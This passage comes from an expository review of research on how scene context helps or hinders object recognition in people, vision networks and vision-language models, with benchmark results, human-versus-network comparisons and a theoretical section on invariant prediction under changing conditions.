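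Attention to the object peaked in the middle layers, roughly the 7th to the 15th, and was higher when the model went on to name the object correctly. It was highest for objects with low relatedness to the scene, then medium, then high, and lowest for the original objects. The order was the same when the model named the object incorrectly. The model may therefore detect that an object is out of place without being able to identify it. Brain responses suggest that people can do the same.

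Merlo and colleagues also modelled attention as a continuous function of how well an object fits its scene. Attention was high for objects that fit badly, lowest for objects that fit fairly well, and somewhat higher for those that fit best. They compare this to Damiano and colleagues' finding that people look most at very expected and very unexpected objects.

The resemblance is weaker than it sounds. On a scale of fit from 0 to 1, attention is lowest at 0.76 in COOCo and 0.66 in VISIONS, so it falls over most of the range. The fitted equations imply that the rise at the well-fitting end is about a tenth the size of the fall in COOCo and about a quarter in VISIONS. The analysis also left out COOCo's original objects, which presumably fit best and received the least attention. The VISIONS photographs show that the greater attention to unfitting objects is not simply a reaction to editing flaws.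 But these results come from one small model, and attention weights are not the same as looking. A patch can also carry information from elsewhere in the picture, as the patches did in Bersch and colleagues' study.

### Inferring the scene from one object

A model that predicts which objects appear in a kitchen should also be able to infer a kitchen from a stove. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2026), in *Contextual Inference from Single Objects in Vision-Language Models*, tested this with 2,392 objects from photographs of eight kinds of scene. They showed each object in its full scene and alone on a grey background, and asked LLaVA-1.5-13B (2023) and InternVL3.5-14B (2025) which kind of scene it came from.

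Given only the object, LLaVA chose the right scene 58.6% of the time and InternVL 53.4%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Many of the errors were reasonable; for example, a sink could be in a bathroom or a kitchen. When the researchers accepted any scene in which the object sometimes occurs, both models scored about 85%. LLaVA scored 94% at telling indoors from outdoors, and InternVL scored 85%.

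Two probabilities helped to predict which objects would reveal their scene:

frequency = P(object | scene)

specificity = P(scene | object)

The best predictor of success for both models was how specific an object was to its scene. Toilets are both frequent in bathrooms and specific to them, while windows are frequent in bedrooms but not specific to them, since most rooms have one. Frequency and size also helped predict success. Whether an object was an anchor, such as a stove, made no further difference once the analysis included these properties.

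Wiesmann and Võ studied the same ability in people in 2023. According to Vilas and colleagues, they found that people can also tell the kind of scene from a single object, are better at telling indoors from outdoors, and gain nothing extra from anchors. The models may have learned much the same statistics as people. However, nobody tested people and models on the same pictures, so the results show a similar pattern but not whether people and models perform equally well.

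The models could sometimes choose the right scene for an object without identifying the object correctly. LLaVA did so for 41.8% of the objects it misidentified, and InternVL for 31.0%. Colours, textures and shapes can suggest where an object belongs even when they are not enough to identify it. An object's name was more informative than its appearance. When the researchers gave the models the name and an uninformative image, the two models chose a plausible scene 90% and 95% of the time.

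### Opposite effects of the full scene

Vilas and colleagues also asked both models to pick the object's name from eight options. LLaVA was correct for 62% of objects in the full scene and 71% on a grey background, while InternVL was correct for 91% and 76%. The scene appears to distract LLaVA and help InternVL.

The form of the question makes these results hard to interpret. The models were asked which object was present in the image, and with the full scene they were not told which object was meant. A kitchen contains many objects, so part of LLaVA's loss may come from choosing among them rather than from difficulty recognising the target. The seven wrong options were objects typical of the other kinds of scene, so a model could recognise a kitchen and pick the only kitchen object on the list without identifying the target. InternVL's 91% may include many such choices. Its lower score on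 the grey background could also reflect the background being unfamiliar, as in other tests with blank baselines.

Measurements inside the models add some evidence that LLaVA's representation of an object depends more on the surroundings than InternVL's does. Vilas and colleagues compared each model's internal representations of the object's patches with and without the scene. The average similarity (1 means no change in direction) was 0.57 for LLaVA and 0.68 for InternVL. In both models, objects whose representations changed less were easier to name and place, even after correcting for size. Many clear, distinctive features could produce both stable representations and better answers, so this result does not show that the stability causes the better answers.

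The researchers also applied the logit lens to the object's patches to measure how strongly each layer indicated the correct scene. In both models, this strength predicted from the first layer onwards whether the answer would be right. Information about indoors and outdoors emerged only later in InternVL, and in LLaVA the patches did not help predict the answer until the last few layers. The models therefore do not seem to identify a kitchen first and then infer that it is indoors, at least not in the object's patches. Because the study covers only two models, which also differ in age, language component and image resolution, it cannot show which design choice makes a model more or less dependent on the scene.

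### Other ways to break expectations

*Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (Lin, Su and colleagues, 2026) presents ContraSense, a set of 4,698 images showing five kinds of surprise: objects in the wrong setting, wrong attributes such as a black banana, wrong sizes, physical impossibilities, and wrong functions or states such as burning ice. GPT-4.1 wrote descriptions, an image generator turned them into images, and five people removed or corrected the faulty ones.

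Each image has six multiple-choice questions about the kinds of object, their colours and number, the relation between them, and what is strange. In the main score, an image counts as correct only if all six answers are correct. People scored 96%. The best model, GPT-4.1 (2025), scored 60.0%, compared with 54.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025), 52.1% for GPT-4o (2024) and 36.9% for LLaVA-NeXT-8B (2024).

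This measure is strict. If errors on the six questions were independent and equally common, a model scoring 60% would get about 92% of single questions right. GPT-4.1 scored 86.1% on ordinary images, but those images came with an easier set of questions. When Lin and colleagues replaced the ordinary images with noise, the models still got more than 95% of the commonsense questions right on average. The 26-point difference between strange and ordinary images therefore overstates how much strangeness affects GPT-4.1's vision.

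All eight models tested did best on objects in the wrong setting. GPT-4.1 scored 62.3% on these, about the same as on objects of the wrong size (62.2%) but much better than on objects with the wrong function or state (45.5%). The categories overlap, since one image can contain several kinds of surprise, and people also have to infer a function from more than appearance. Still, tests that only move objects into the wrong scenes may overstate how well models handle surprises.

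### Models released in 2026

ContraSense and the other tests above cover models from 2025 or earlier. Several tests from 2026 include newer models, but none isolates how a scene affects a model's response to an intact object.

The closest test is part of ReactBench. Zhou and colleagues found pairs of things that usually occur together, such as a skateboard and its wheels, erased one from the photograph and asked about it. Qwen3.5-27B (2026) answered 48.0% of the questions correctly, while the older Qwen3-VL-32B (2025) answered 64.5% correctly. But some of the questions are leading. One asks what material the wheels are made of and includes "there are no wheels" among the answers. So the test measures whether a model will contradict the question as well as how much it relies on familiar pairings.

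Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MissingBench-Verified*, use more neutral questions. They removed one essential part from the object in each of 452 images, for example a bicycle's handlebar, and asked whether the part was clearly visible, hard to see or not visible. The rest of the bicycle acts as the context that makes a handlebar likely. In October 2026 they tested nine models from that year:

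| Model | Correct, part removed | Correct, part present |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 70.1% | 97.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 54.2% | 98.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 46.9% | 99.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 42.7% | 99.1% |
| Three people | 97.6% | 100% |

The other five models scored between 40% and 60% when the part was missing. The human figure is slightly inflated, because the researchers re-edited 21 images until most of the people answered correctly, but that can't account for a gap this large. Telling the models that an object detector had failed to find the part helped, but between 44% and 85% of each model's errors remained.

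The cause may lie partly in how a model turns visual information into an answer. Luo and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell edited photographs from originals using the internal state of Qwen3-VL-8B, and it was more accurate than the model's own answers. This is similar to the vision transformer whose patches held the right label while its final answer was wrong. However, the classifier may have learned to recognise traces of the editing rather than the missing part.

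*Seeing is Believing* (Ma, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) measures each model's expectations separately by asking a question without the image, recording the answer, and asking again with an image that contradicts it. In one example, a boy has written the wrong answer to a sum, and most models report the correct answer instead of what he wrote. After seeing the contradicting image, GPT-5.5 (2026) kept its original answer 26.0% of the time, Gemini 3 Flash (2025) 28.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) 30.4%. These expectations come from the question and from general knowledge, so the test shows that models can override what they see but doesn't measure how much the scene contributes.

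Larger models generally do better at this in the overall figures from Ma and colleagues, who nevertheless write that size does not help. The share of answers that stayed the same fell from 63.2% for Qwen2.5-VL with 3 billion parameters to 37.0% with 72 billion. It also fell in the other model families, apart from a tiny rise between the two largest versions of InternVL3. Asking a model to reason step by step did not help. It raised the share for Qwen3-VL-8B from 42.7% to 47.7%, and in Li and colleagues' tests it slightly lowered the same model's score. Unlike a person's second look, reasoning in words adds no new evidence about the object, and it may reinforce the model's initial expectation.

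## How do people and networks compare on the same images?

Most studies of scene context test either people or networks, so an apparent difference may come from the images or the task. Fewer studies have shown both the same images. In these, people and networks usually both did worse when an object did not fit its scene, but they differed in how much a fitting scene helped and in which parts of it they used.

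### The object alone and the background alone

In 2016, Zhu and colleagues compared people with AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012. They split ImageNet photographs along the rectangle that marks the labelled object. One set of pictures showed only the inside of the rectangle, and the other showed the rest of the photograph with the rectangle blacked out. Few people can remember ImageNet's 1,000 labels, so the researchers merged them into 127 broader ones. Volunteers who knew these labels spent about two minutes on each picture and gave five guesses.

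| Picture | Guesses allowed | People | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object only | One | 81.3% | 75.3% |
| Object only | Five | 95.8% | 93.9% |
| Background only | One | 18.4% | 41.7% |
| Background only | Five | 39.8% | 73.8% |

People did better than the network with objects, and the network did much better with backgrounds. Zhu and colleagues conclude that people classify images mainly by the object, while networks rely more on context. The human lead with objects is less certain than the network's lead with backgrounds, because a score of 81% on 256 pictures has a margin of error of about 5 points.

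The large gap for backgrounds is also weak evidence about ordinary networks, because the researchers trained a separate copy of AlexNet for each kind of picture. The copy tested on backgrounds was trained on 289,031 pictures with the object missing, while the volunteers had no such practice. With all 1,000 labels, this copy named 14.4% of backgrounds correctly, compared with 3.8% for a copy with ordinary training. The ordinary copy also did worse on objects alone, naming 50.7% correctly compared with 60.8% for the copy trained on them. People would probably have had a larger lead over an ordinary network on objects, and might not have fallen behind it on backgrounds.

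### A fifth of a second to look

In 2020, Mengmi Zhang, Claire Tseng and Gabriel Kreiman tested much faster recognition in *Putting visual object recognition in context*. They ran ten online experiments with 80 people each, using 2,259 COCO photographs of 55 kinds of object. A box showed where the object would be, then the picture appeared, usually for 200 milliseconds, and the participant typed one word. An answer counted as correct if it matched any name that other people had given the object with unlimited viewing time.

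The researchers built a network called CATNet for the comparison. One of its two streams processes an enlarged crop of the object, much as the fovea takes in fine detail, and the other processes the whole picture. Over several steps, the network shifts its attention between regions of both and chooses one of 55 labels. They trained it only on intact COCO photographs, not on the altered pictures or people's answers.

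Context mattered far more for small objects than for large ones. When the object was about 1 degree wide, people were 4.7 times as accurate with the full scene as with the object alone, and CATNet was 2.5 times as accurate. At about 8 degrees, the ratios were 1.1 for people and 1.05 for CATNet. The odds rule predicts this pattern, but the 1982 experiments with line drawings had left it unclear.

Other experiments changed the surroundings to find out which parts of them help:

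- **Blur.** Moderately blurred surroundings helped people as much as sharp ones, and the benefit disappeared only with heavy blur. CATNet showed the same pattern.
- **Texture.** Replacing the scene with a texture that kept its low-level statistics gave people no help and slightly hurt them. It helped CATNet a little, but only with the smallest objects.
- **Layout.** Cutting the picture into four pieces and rearranging them made no difference. Sixteen pieces made people less accurate, while CATNet lost accuracy only with 64.

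People therefore seem to depend more on the arrangement of the scene than CATNet does, as the comparison with DINOv3 also suggested.

The scene also helped people quickly. They were about as accurate after 50 milliseconds as after 200, and seeing the scene alone for 25 milliseconds before the object was enough to help. Showing a mask immediately after a 50- or 100-millisecond picture reduced the scene's benefit but did not affect recognition of objects shown alone. Using the scene may therefore require processing that continues after the picture has gone, which would fit the brain recordings in which the scene's benefit appeared about 100 milliseconds late. CATNet's accuracy did not depend on exposure time either, but that similarity means little because the researchers simply chose to count each of its steps as 25 milliseconds.

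Davenport had found almost no benefit from a fitting scene when she showed it separately from the object. But her objects were prominent, and she showed the two pictures half a second apart. People who typed an answer could also have been guessing from partial evidence, as in the older naming experiments.

### Original scenes and borrowed ones

In some of the experiments, the researchers pasted the object into another photograph. A fitting background came from a photograph of the same kind of object, and an unfitting one from a photograph of a different kind. Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *When Pigs Fly*, later gave these pictures to several networks and published the results beside the human scores:

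| Object width | Viewer | Original scene | Another fitting scene | Unfitting scene | Object alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 degree | People | 56.0% | 18.8% | 5.9% | 10.1% |
| | Faster R-CNN (2015) | 24.9% | 10.9% | 5.9% | 7.2% |
| | CATNet (2020) | 37.5% | 29.2% | 3.6% | 6.1% |
| | CRTNet (2021) | 50.2% | 43.9% | 10.6% | 17.4% |
| 7 to 9 degrees | People | 88.7% | 70.7% | 59.0% | 77.4% |
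| | Faster R-CNN (2015) | 71.5% | 64.3% | 55.0% | 64.6% |
| | CATNet (2020) | 81.8% | 78.9% | 47.6% | 74.8% |
| | CRTNet (2021) | 92.9% | 87.7% | 66.4% | 83.0% |

People and all the networks did best when the object was in its original scene and worst when it was in an unfitting one. Scene context can therefore both help and interfere, in people and in networks, at least when the baseline is the object by itself.

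People and networks differ most when the object is pasted into another fitting scene. With small objects, the original scene raised people's accuracy by 46 points over the object alone, but another fitting scene raised it by only 9. For CRTNet, the increases were 33 and 27 points. With large objects, people did worse in another fitting scene than with no scene, while CATNet and CRTNet still improved slightly. Bomatter and colleagues suggest that the pasted objects had unnatural edges or the wrong size relative to their neighbours, or that the original photograph held clues specific to that object. If so, people were using details such as relative size and exact position, while the two newer networks relied mostly on the general type of scene.

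Pasting also causes some of the loss in accuracy in unfitting scenes. DenseNet, a convolutional network from 2016, received only the crop and a few pixels around it, yet its accuracy on large objects fell from 74.9% to 63.5%. The scene's meaning should not affect a network that doesn't receive the scene, so edges and nearby pixels may also explain some of the others' losses in this column.

CRTNet has two streams like CATNet, but it makes two predictions, one from the crop alone and one from the crop and scene together. It also estimates its confidence in the first prediction, *p*, on a scale from 0 to 1, and mixes the two:

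final prediction = *p* × (prediction from object) + (1 − *p*) × (prediction from object and scene)

Suppose the prediction from the object alone gives "mug" a probability of 80%, but the mug is in a bathroom and the prediction that includes the scene gives it only 30%. The final probability is 75% if the confidence is 0.9, but 40% if the confidence is 0.2, for instance because the mug is blurred. Clear object evidence also outweighs the prior under the odds rule, but that rule multiplies the two kinds of evidence, while CRTNet averages its predictions.

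### Floating, misplaced and enlarged objects

Bomatter and colleagues also built 15,773 pictures of rooms in a simulated home, which let them break one expectation at a time. They lifted an object 25 centimetres into the air, put it somewhere unlikely (such as a microwave in a bathroom), or enlarged it two to four times. Some pictures combined floating with an unlikely place, and others replaced the whole scene around the object with grey or random noise. Four hundred people saw pictures for 200 milliseconds each and typed a name for the object. The networks were trained on real photographs to recognise the 16 kinds of object that appeared in both collections.

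People did worse with each of the three violations, by similar amounts. In Biederman and colleagues' line drawings, by contrast, a wrong size did the most harm. But enlarging an object also makes it easier to see, so the wrong size may have hurt more than the scores show. With small objects, people were slightly less accurate when floating was the only violation than when there was no scene, and much less accurate when the object floated in an unlikely place.

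CRTNet was also less accurate with every violation, but it gained less from normal scenes than people did. According to the first version of the paper, a normal scene improved people's recognition by about 20% for small objects and 10% for large ones, compared with 4% for both in CRTNet.

Bomatter and colleagues emphasise that CRTNet's accuracy across 12 combinations of condition and object size correlated with people's at 0.89, higher than Faster R-CNN (0.73), DenseNet (0.66) or CATNet (0.36). That is weak evidence that CRTNet uses context as people do, because its prediction from the object alone also correlated with people's accuracy at 0.89. Large objects are easier than small ones for almost any person or network, which could produce much of the correlation. The same caution applies to CATNet's correlations of 0.87 to 0.95 with people in the 2020 experiments. DeepLab, a network that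 labels every pixel and was adapted for the task, reached 0.81 to 0.91, and its average accuracy was higher than CATNet's in two of the seven experiments.

### The giant toothbrush

Eckstein, Koehler and colleagues (2017) also studied size in *Humans, but Not Deep Neural Networks, Often Miss Giant Targets in Scenes*. Sixty students read the name of an object, such as "toothbrush", and then had one second to search a computer-generated scene for it. The object was present half the time. In a third of those scenes it was three to four times too large for its surroundings, which should have made it easier to see.

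The students missed more objects at giant size than at normal size, and their sensitivity (d′) fell from 2.09 to 1.68. To check that the giant objects were recognisable, the researchers showed them alone to 105 other people. Among the 30 objects that more than 80% of these people could name, the students missed 16% at normal size and 29% at giant size. The students found the target nearly every time when the researchers enlarged the whole scene with it, so the cause was the mismatch between the object's size and the scene, not its size on the screen.

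Even when the students looked straight at the target, they missed 24% of the giant ones and 12% of the normal ones, so a failure to look at the objects doesn't explain all the misses. The students may not have seen a giant toothbrush at all, or they may have seen its shape and rejected it as too big, so the dispute over perception and guessing applies here too.

Three detectors from 2015 and 2016 (Faster R-CNN, R-FCN and YOLO) did not show this weakness. The researchers tested them on 12 of the students' scenes and 31 others, and the detectors did not assign lower probabilities to giant targets.

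Eckstein and colleagues argue that people miss giant targets because they use size to quickly reject the many things that resemble the target, which is a useful strategy in search. In one photograph, Faster R-CNN gave a probability of 0.5 that a computer keyboard near a person's hand was a mobile phone. People easily ruled this out because the keyboard was five times as large as the hand.

In the odds rule, expected size is part of the contextual prior. Suppose an object's shape favours "phone" by 20 to 1, but the odds against a phone of that size are 1,000 to 1. The combined odds are 50 to 1 against, so the searcher moves on. The same calculation would reject a real giant phone, but such phones are so rare that the strategy causes few mistakes. Eckstein and colleagues add that people need this strategy more than networks do, because objects away from the fovea are blurry and easy to confuse.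 People can also adjust. The students missed fewer giant objects in the last of five blocks of trials.

There is less evidence on false alarms than on misses. It comes from ten real photographs, five of which the researchers chose because Faster R-CNN had made a mistake on them. The results show that people avoid these particular errors, but not how often detectors make them. Object size does affect at least some networks, since CRTNet, like people, did worse when Bomatter and colleagues enlarged an object.

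### Why would a coherent scene help people but not networks?

In *VLMs using language-guided inference capture context-sensitivity of human object recognition behavior*, Rajaei, Cichy and Soltanian-Zadeh (2026) compared people with several kinds of model, including vision-language models such as CLIP (2021). They placed objects in simulated indoor scenes and either left the scene intact or phase-scrambled it. Phase-scrambling keeps the contrast at each scale and orientation but shifts the patterns at random, so a room becomes a cloudy texture with no recognisable objects.

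In their 2025 preprint, Rajaei and colleagues report that people recognised objects better in intact scenes, particularly when the objects were partly hidden, crowded together or at an unusual angle. This is more direct evidence than the older experiments gave that scenes help people recognise partly hidden objects. Convolutional networks and vision transformers with no language training did not show this advantage. Vision-language models came closest to people, especially with language-guided inference, in which a model compares the image with the written names of possible objects.

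The result is puzzling because networks gain nothing from a coherent scene, even though plenty of evidence shows that they depend on backgrounds.

The two findings rest on different comparisons, which is part of the answer. Suppose a network names 80% of objects in fitting scenes, 80% in scrambled ones and 60% in unfitting ones. It depends heavily on an object's surroundings, but all of the effect is interference, because unfitting scenes lower its accuracy and fitting scenes don't raise it above the scrambled level. DINOv3 behaved much like this in STRANGE-Bench.

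The choice of baseline can also change the result. An intact room gives information about the object but also surrounds it with clutter, while a cloudy texture does neither. If the information adds 10 points to a network's accuracy and the clutter takes 10 away, an intact room will seem to have no effect. In *Depth in convolutional neural networks solves scene segmentation* (2020), Noor Seijdel and colleagues compared fitting scenes with a plain white background. People were most accurate on white, while networks did equally well or better in fitting scenes. So networks gained at least as much from a fitting scene as people did, the opposite of what Rajaei and colleagues found with scrambled scenes. The white background may help people by removing clutter and hurt networks by being unfamiliar.

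A third possibility is the readout, meaning how a researcher gets an answer from a network. When an ordinary classifier has to label an intact living room, a sofa and a lamp compete with the object in question, and scrambling removes the competition. CATNet and Faster R-CNN did not have this problem in the earlier tests because they had the object's location. Both are vision-only networks, and both gained from the full scene, CATNet much more than it gained from a texture. VGG16 (2014), an ordinary classifier without the object's location, scored close to chance on the same photographs. Giving a vision-language model a list of candidate names may similarly reduce the competition by excluding answers such as "sofa".

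Training labels could add to the difference. An ImageNet photograph has one label, so a network needs to learn only the background features that separate one label from another. The sea helps to tell a whale from a cow, but most living rooms do little to tell a lamp from a vase. Captions often name several objects and the place, so learning what belongs in a room is more useful for a model like CLIP. Networks also nearly always see an object and its scene together. *Machine vision benefits from human contextual expectations* (2019) points out that people have an advantage here, because they often see a scene after an object has moved away and can learn about the two separately.

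Rajaei and colleagues conclude that a model needs semantically rich representations organised by category to be sensitive to context. CATNet's results make it unlikely that language training is necessary. Language training may be one way to help a network benefit from context, and telling the network which object to name may be another. Testing the same networks on objects in scenes that fit them, scenes that don't, and scrambled scenes, with and without giving the object's location, would help to separate these two effects.

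### Separating the object from its background

If an unfitting scene makes networks less accurate because they mix object and background together, a network that keeps the two apart should lose less accuracy. Seijdel and colleagues tested this with seven ResNets of 6 to 152 layers. ResNets are convolutional networks from 2015 that researchers can extend by adding layers. The pictures showed 27 kinds of object on white, fitting and unfitting backgrounds. Forty people saw each picture for 32 milliseconds, followed by a mask, and chose the object's name from 27 options.

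The difference in recognition between fitting and unfitting backgrounds was largest in the shallowest networks and shrank as the networks got deeper. Adding noise to the object reduced recognition modestly on fitting backgrounds and severely on unfitting ones, while adding noise to an unfitting background improved it. When the researchers slid a grey patch across each picture to find which parts affected the answer, covering the background had less effect on deeper networks.

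In a second experiment, Seijdel and colleagues trained four of the smaller designs either on whole photographs or on objects with the background removed. The shallow networks learned faster without backgrounds, but for deeper ones the difference in accuracy soon disappeared. They conclude that a deep network learns to separate an object from its surroundings without any special mechanism. They suggest that the brain may get the same result by sending signals back and forth through fewer layers. A network with such recurrent connections performed like a very deep one, although it also differed from the simpler network in other ways.

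Their scoring probably makes deep networks look less dependent on context than they are, because an answer counted as correct if the right label was among the network's top five out of 1,000. Under that rule, nearly all of the found-but-lost errors in Bersch and colleagues' study would have counted as successes. The results of the grey-patch test could also just mean that deeper networks cope better with the loss of any part of a picture, since covering parts of the object often affected them less too.

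### Learned associations between animals and places

People know that polar bears live on ice even when they see only the bear. *The representational hierarchy in human and artificial visual systems* (Bracci, Mraz and colleagues, 2023) tested whether networks learn such associations, using separate pictures of six animals and of the six places where they typically live. The animal pictures had neutral backgrounds, so a polar bear and ice could not seem alike just because both pictures contained ice.

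The researchers scanned 19 people with fMRI and compared the activity patterns for every pair of pictures. They then compared the internal representations of the same pictures in four convolutional networks from 2012 to 2015. If a system has learned to associate polar bears with ice, its patterns for the polar bear and the ice should be more alike than those for the polar bear and the jungle.

In both people and networks, the middle stages of processing mainly separated animals from places, and the associations appeared later. In the networks, they were strongest in the final layers, where the similarities between pictures correlated at 0.46 to 0.65 with people's judgements of what goes together. *Contextual associations represented both in neural networks and human behavior* (2022) similarly reports that the more alike two contextually related objects were in a network's later layers, the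 more strongly people rated them as related.

In people, the associations between animals and places appeared in frontal and parietal regions, not in the visual areas that process animals and scenes. This may partly reflect the task, because participants were judging how likely each picture was to occur with the one before it. So the study doesn't show that these regions link animals with places when someone is only trying to recognise the animal.

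Bracci and colleagues then trained AlexNet on sets of pictures that differed in how often each kind of object appeared on its own type of background.

| How closely objects and backgrounds went together in training | Strength of the association in the network |
|---|---|
| Not at all (0%) | 0.01 |
| 58% | 0.20 |
| 83% | 0.27 |
| Always (100%) | 0.32 |

Accuracy on test pictures was 85% when objects and backgrounds were perfectly paired, and below 72% in the other conditions. The network could not distinguish meaningful pairings from arbitrary ones, and it learned both. The trained network may therefore associate polar bears with ice, as people do, without having learned to distinguish the bear from the ice.

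The researchers also found that activity patterns in people's scene-processing brain areas reflected how easily someone could move through a place. A network did not represent this property even after training to recognise scenes. That training only required it to label scenes, whereas people also have to move through them.

### Viewing times, answer formats and overall pattern

None of these comparisons tested people and networks under equal conditions. People saw each picture for 32 milliseconds in Seijdel and colleagues' study, 200 milliseconds in the tests of CATNet and CRTNet, one second in the search for giant objects, and about two minutes in Zhu and colleagues' test. A network processes every part of a picture in detail and has no comparable time limit. The viewing time for the volunteers in STRANGE-Bench is unknown.

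People and networks also answered in different ways. CATNet chose from 55 labels, so a random guess had a 1.8% chance of being right, while people could type any word. CRTNet's higher scores on large objects therefore do not show that it recognizes them better than people do. In Seijdel and colleagues' study, people chose one of 27 names, while networks had five guesses from 1,000. Changes in a person's or network's accuracy between conditions are more informative than the accuracy itself, although a ceiling effect or lenient scoring can distort them too.

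Most of the vision-only networks are also old. In *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* (2026), recent vision transformers and CoCa, a vision-language model from 2022, matched or exceeded people's accuracy, and their pattern of answers was closer to people's than that of convolutional networks. The table below includes tests of giant objects and borrowed scenes that nobody has repeated with such models.

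The table includes only tests that gave people and models the same pictures, so it leaves out the resemblance Merlo and colleagues saw between LLaVA-OneVision's attention and people's eye movements. A dash means the study did not test that kind of model.

| Test | People | Vision-only networks | Vision-language models | Same pattern? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object or background alone (Zhu and colleagues) | Better with objects | AlexNet (2012) better with backgrounds after special training | – | No |
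| Small object, with and without its original scene (*Putting visual object recognition in context*) | Large gain | CATNet (2020): large gain | – | Yes |
| Object moved to another fitting scene (Bomatter and colleagues) | Most of the gain disappears | CATNet and CRTNet (2020–21) keep most of it | – | No |
| Floating, misplaced or enlarged object (Bomatter and colleagues) | Less accurate | CRTNet (2021): less accurate | – | Yes, in direction |
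| Search for a giant object (Eckstein and colleagues) | More misses | Detectors (2015–16): no change | – | No |
| Intact or phase-scrambled scene (Rajaei and colleagues) | Better in intact scenes | No advantage | CLIP-like models (2021 onwards) come closest to people | Only for vision-language models |
| White, fitting or unfitting background (Seijdel and colleagues) | Best on white, worst on unfitting | ResNets (2015): as good or better on fitting, worst on unfitting | – | Partly |
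| Associations between animals and places (Bracci and colleagues) | Present in judgements and late brain regions | Networks from 2012–15: present in final layers | – | Yes, but networks may learn them differently |
| All six questions about a strange image (Lin and colleagues) | 96% correct | – | GPT-4.1 (2025), the best model: 60% | No |

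## In theory, when does relying on context help after conditions change?

People and networks both lose accuracy when an object is in a scene that doesn't fit it, so a network might be more reliable if it ignored the scene. Theorists have proved that this is the safest choice if the surroundings can change in any way. When the changes are milder, ignoring the scene throws away useful information.

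### The case for ignoring the scene

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, imagine a network that learns to tell cows from camels using photographs in which most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts. The photographs might come from two countries, with 80% of cows in pastures in one and 90% in the other. A cow's shape is the same in both countries, but the link between cows and pastures differs, so that link may differ again in a third.

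Arjovsky and colleagues call each set of conditions an environment. They propose that a network should use only invariant cues, whose relationship with the correct answer is the same in every environment. They judge a network by its average error in the worst environment it could face.

In their numerical example, the task is to predict a quantity Y from its cause, X₁, and its after-effect, X₂:

Y = X₁ + noise

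X₂ = Y + noise

The noise in Y has a variance of 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other, while the noise in X₂ has a variance of 1. X₂ therefore predicts Y much more accurately than X₁ does, and a predictor fitted to either environment gives X₂ more than 90% of the weight. That predictor's average squared error is about 1, compared with 10 or 20 for a predictor that uses only X₁.

Suppose that in a new environment something sets X₂ to a million, whatever the value of Y. The first predictor is then wrong by more than 900,000, while the second has only its usual noise error. Since X₂ could take any value, the worst-case error is bounded only if a predictor gives X₂ no weight.

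Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015) prove a general version of this result in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*. If the relationship between some set of cues and the answer stays the same while everything else can change arbitrarily, no predictor has a lower worst-case error than the best one based on those cues alone. This is because there is always a possible environment where the other cues are useless, and giving them any weight there can only increase the error.

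The invariant predictor can also do better on average. In another of their models, an extra cue is proportional to the answer, but the strength and direction of the link vary randomly between environments. If the link is positive as often as negative and averages zero, ignoring the cue is at least as good on average as fitting one predictor to all the training data. If the link usually has the same direction, ignoring the cue is better only when the link varies enough.

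Both results depend on an assumption about the future. Researchers can check whether a cue has had the same relationship with the answer in all their training environments, but not whether it will keep that relationship in a new one. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues believe no useful guarantee is possible without such an assumption.

### When the scene stands in for missing evidence

In photographs, the obvious invariant cue is the object's own appearance, since a drill looks much the same in any room. But when the drill is blurred or half hidden, its appearance provides less evidence, and the scene may help make up for what is missing.

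Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, work out when such a substitute is worth using. Their example has a visible cause C₂, a hidden cause C₁, and a third measurement X that doesn't affect Y but carries information about C₁:

Y = C₁ + C₂ + noise

X = C₁ − C₂ + noise

The two causes and the two noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose first that someone fits both predictors under these conditions.

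With C₂ alone, the best prediction of Y is C₂. This leaves out C₁ and the noise in Y, each with a variance of 1, so the average squared error is 2. If X is also available, adding it to C₂ gives C₁ plus noise. C₁ and the noise have equal variance, so the best estimate of C₁ is half this sum. That estimate misses half of C₁ and includes half of the noise in X, and each of these adds ¼ to the average squared error. The noise in Y still adds 1, so the total is 1.5.

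The next table gives the error of the same two predictors after conditions change.

| Change | C₂ alone | C₂ and X |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.5 |
| Extra noise of variance d² in X | 2 | 1.5 + d²/4 |
| Extra noise of any size in C₂ | 2 | 1.5 |
| Shift of d in the mean of C₁ | 2 + d² | 1.5 + d²/4 |

Noise in X makes it a less reliable substitute, and once d² exceeds 2 the predictor would do better without it. A shift in the hidden cause C₁ makes X more useful, because X moves with C₁ and so corrects half of the resulting mistake, while C₂ does not reflect the shift. When d is 2, using X increases the error by 0.5 in the first case and reduces it by 3.5 in the second.

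This doesn't contradict the worst-case proof, because the shift in C₁ breaks the proof's assumption. The shift changes the average value of Y for a given C₂, so C₂ is not an invariant cue even though it is a cause of Y. No combination of C₂ and X is invariant under such shifts.

Zuo and Wang's own figures differ from those above because they fit the predictors on a mixture of environments, including some with noisy X. Over 60 test environments, the average error was 3.38 with C₂ alone and 2.29 with X added.

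Zuo and Wang studied tables of numbers, so applying this to images is an analogy. C₂ is what the viewer can see of the object, C₁ is the detail lost to blur or covering, and X is the scene. Extra noise in X is like moving objects into rooms at random. A shift in C₁ is like a change in the objects that a viewer can infer from the surroundings but not from the blurred pixels.

### How doubt about the scene changes the odds

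In the earlier bathroom example, the room favoured "hair dryer" by 20 to 1, and the pixels of a blurred drill favoured "drill" by 2 to 1. Suppose now that half of all bathrooms are under renovation and contain as many drills as hair dryers, but the system can't tell which bathrooms these are. The probability that an object in a bathroom is a hair dryer is then:

½ × 20/21 + ½ × ½ = 0.73

That gives odds of about 2.7 to 1, far below 20 to 1. For the blurred drill, the odds become nearly even, at 1.3 to 1 in favor of the hair dryer. The next table shows the same calculation for other proportions.

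| Bathrooms under renovation | Prior odds for "hair dryer" | Blurred drill | Clear drill |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 to 1 | Hair dryer, 10 to 1 | Drill, 50 to 1 |
| 10% | 9.8 to 1 | Hair dryer, 4.9 to 1 | Drill, 102 to 1 |
| 50% | 2.7 to 1 | Hair dryer, 1.3 to 1 | Drill, 377 to 1 |
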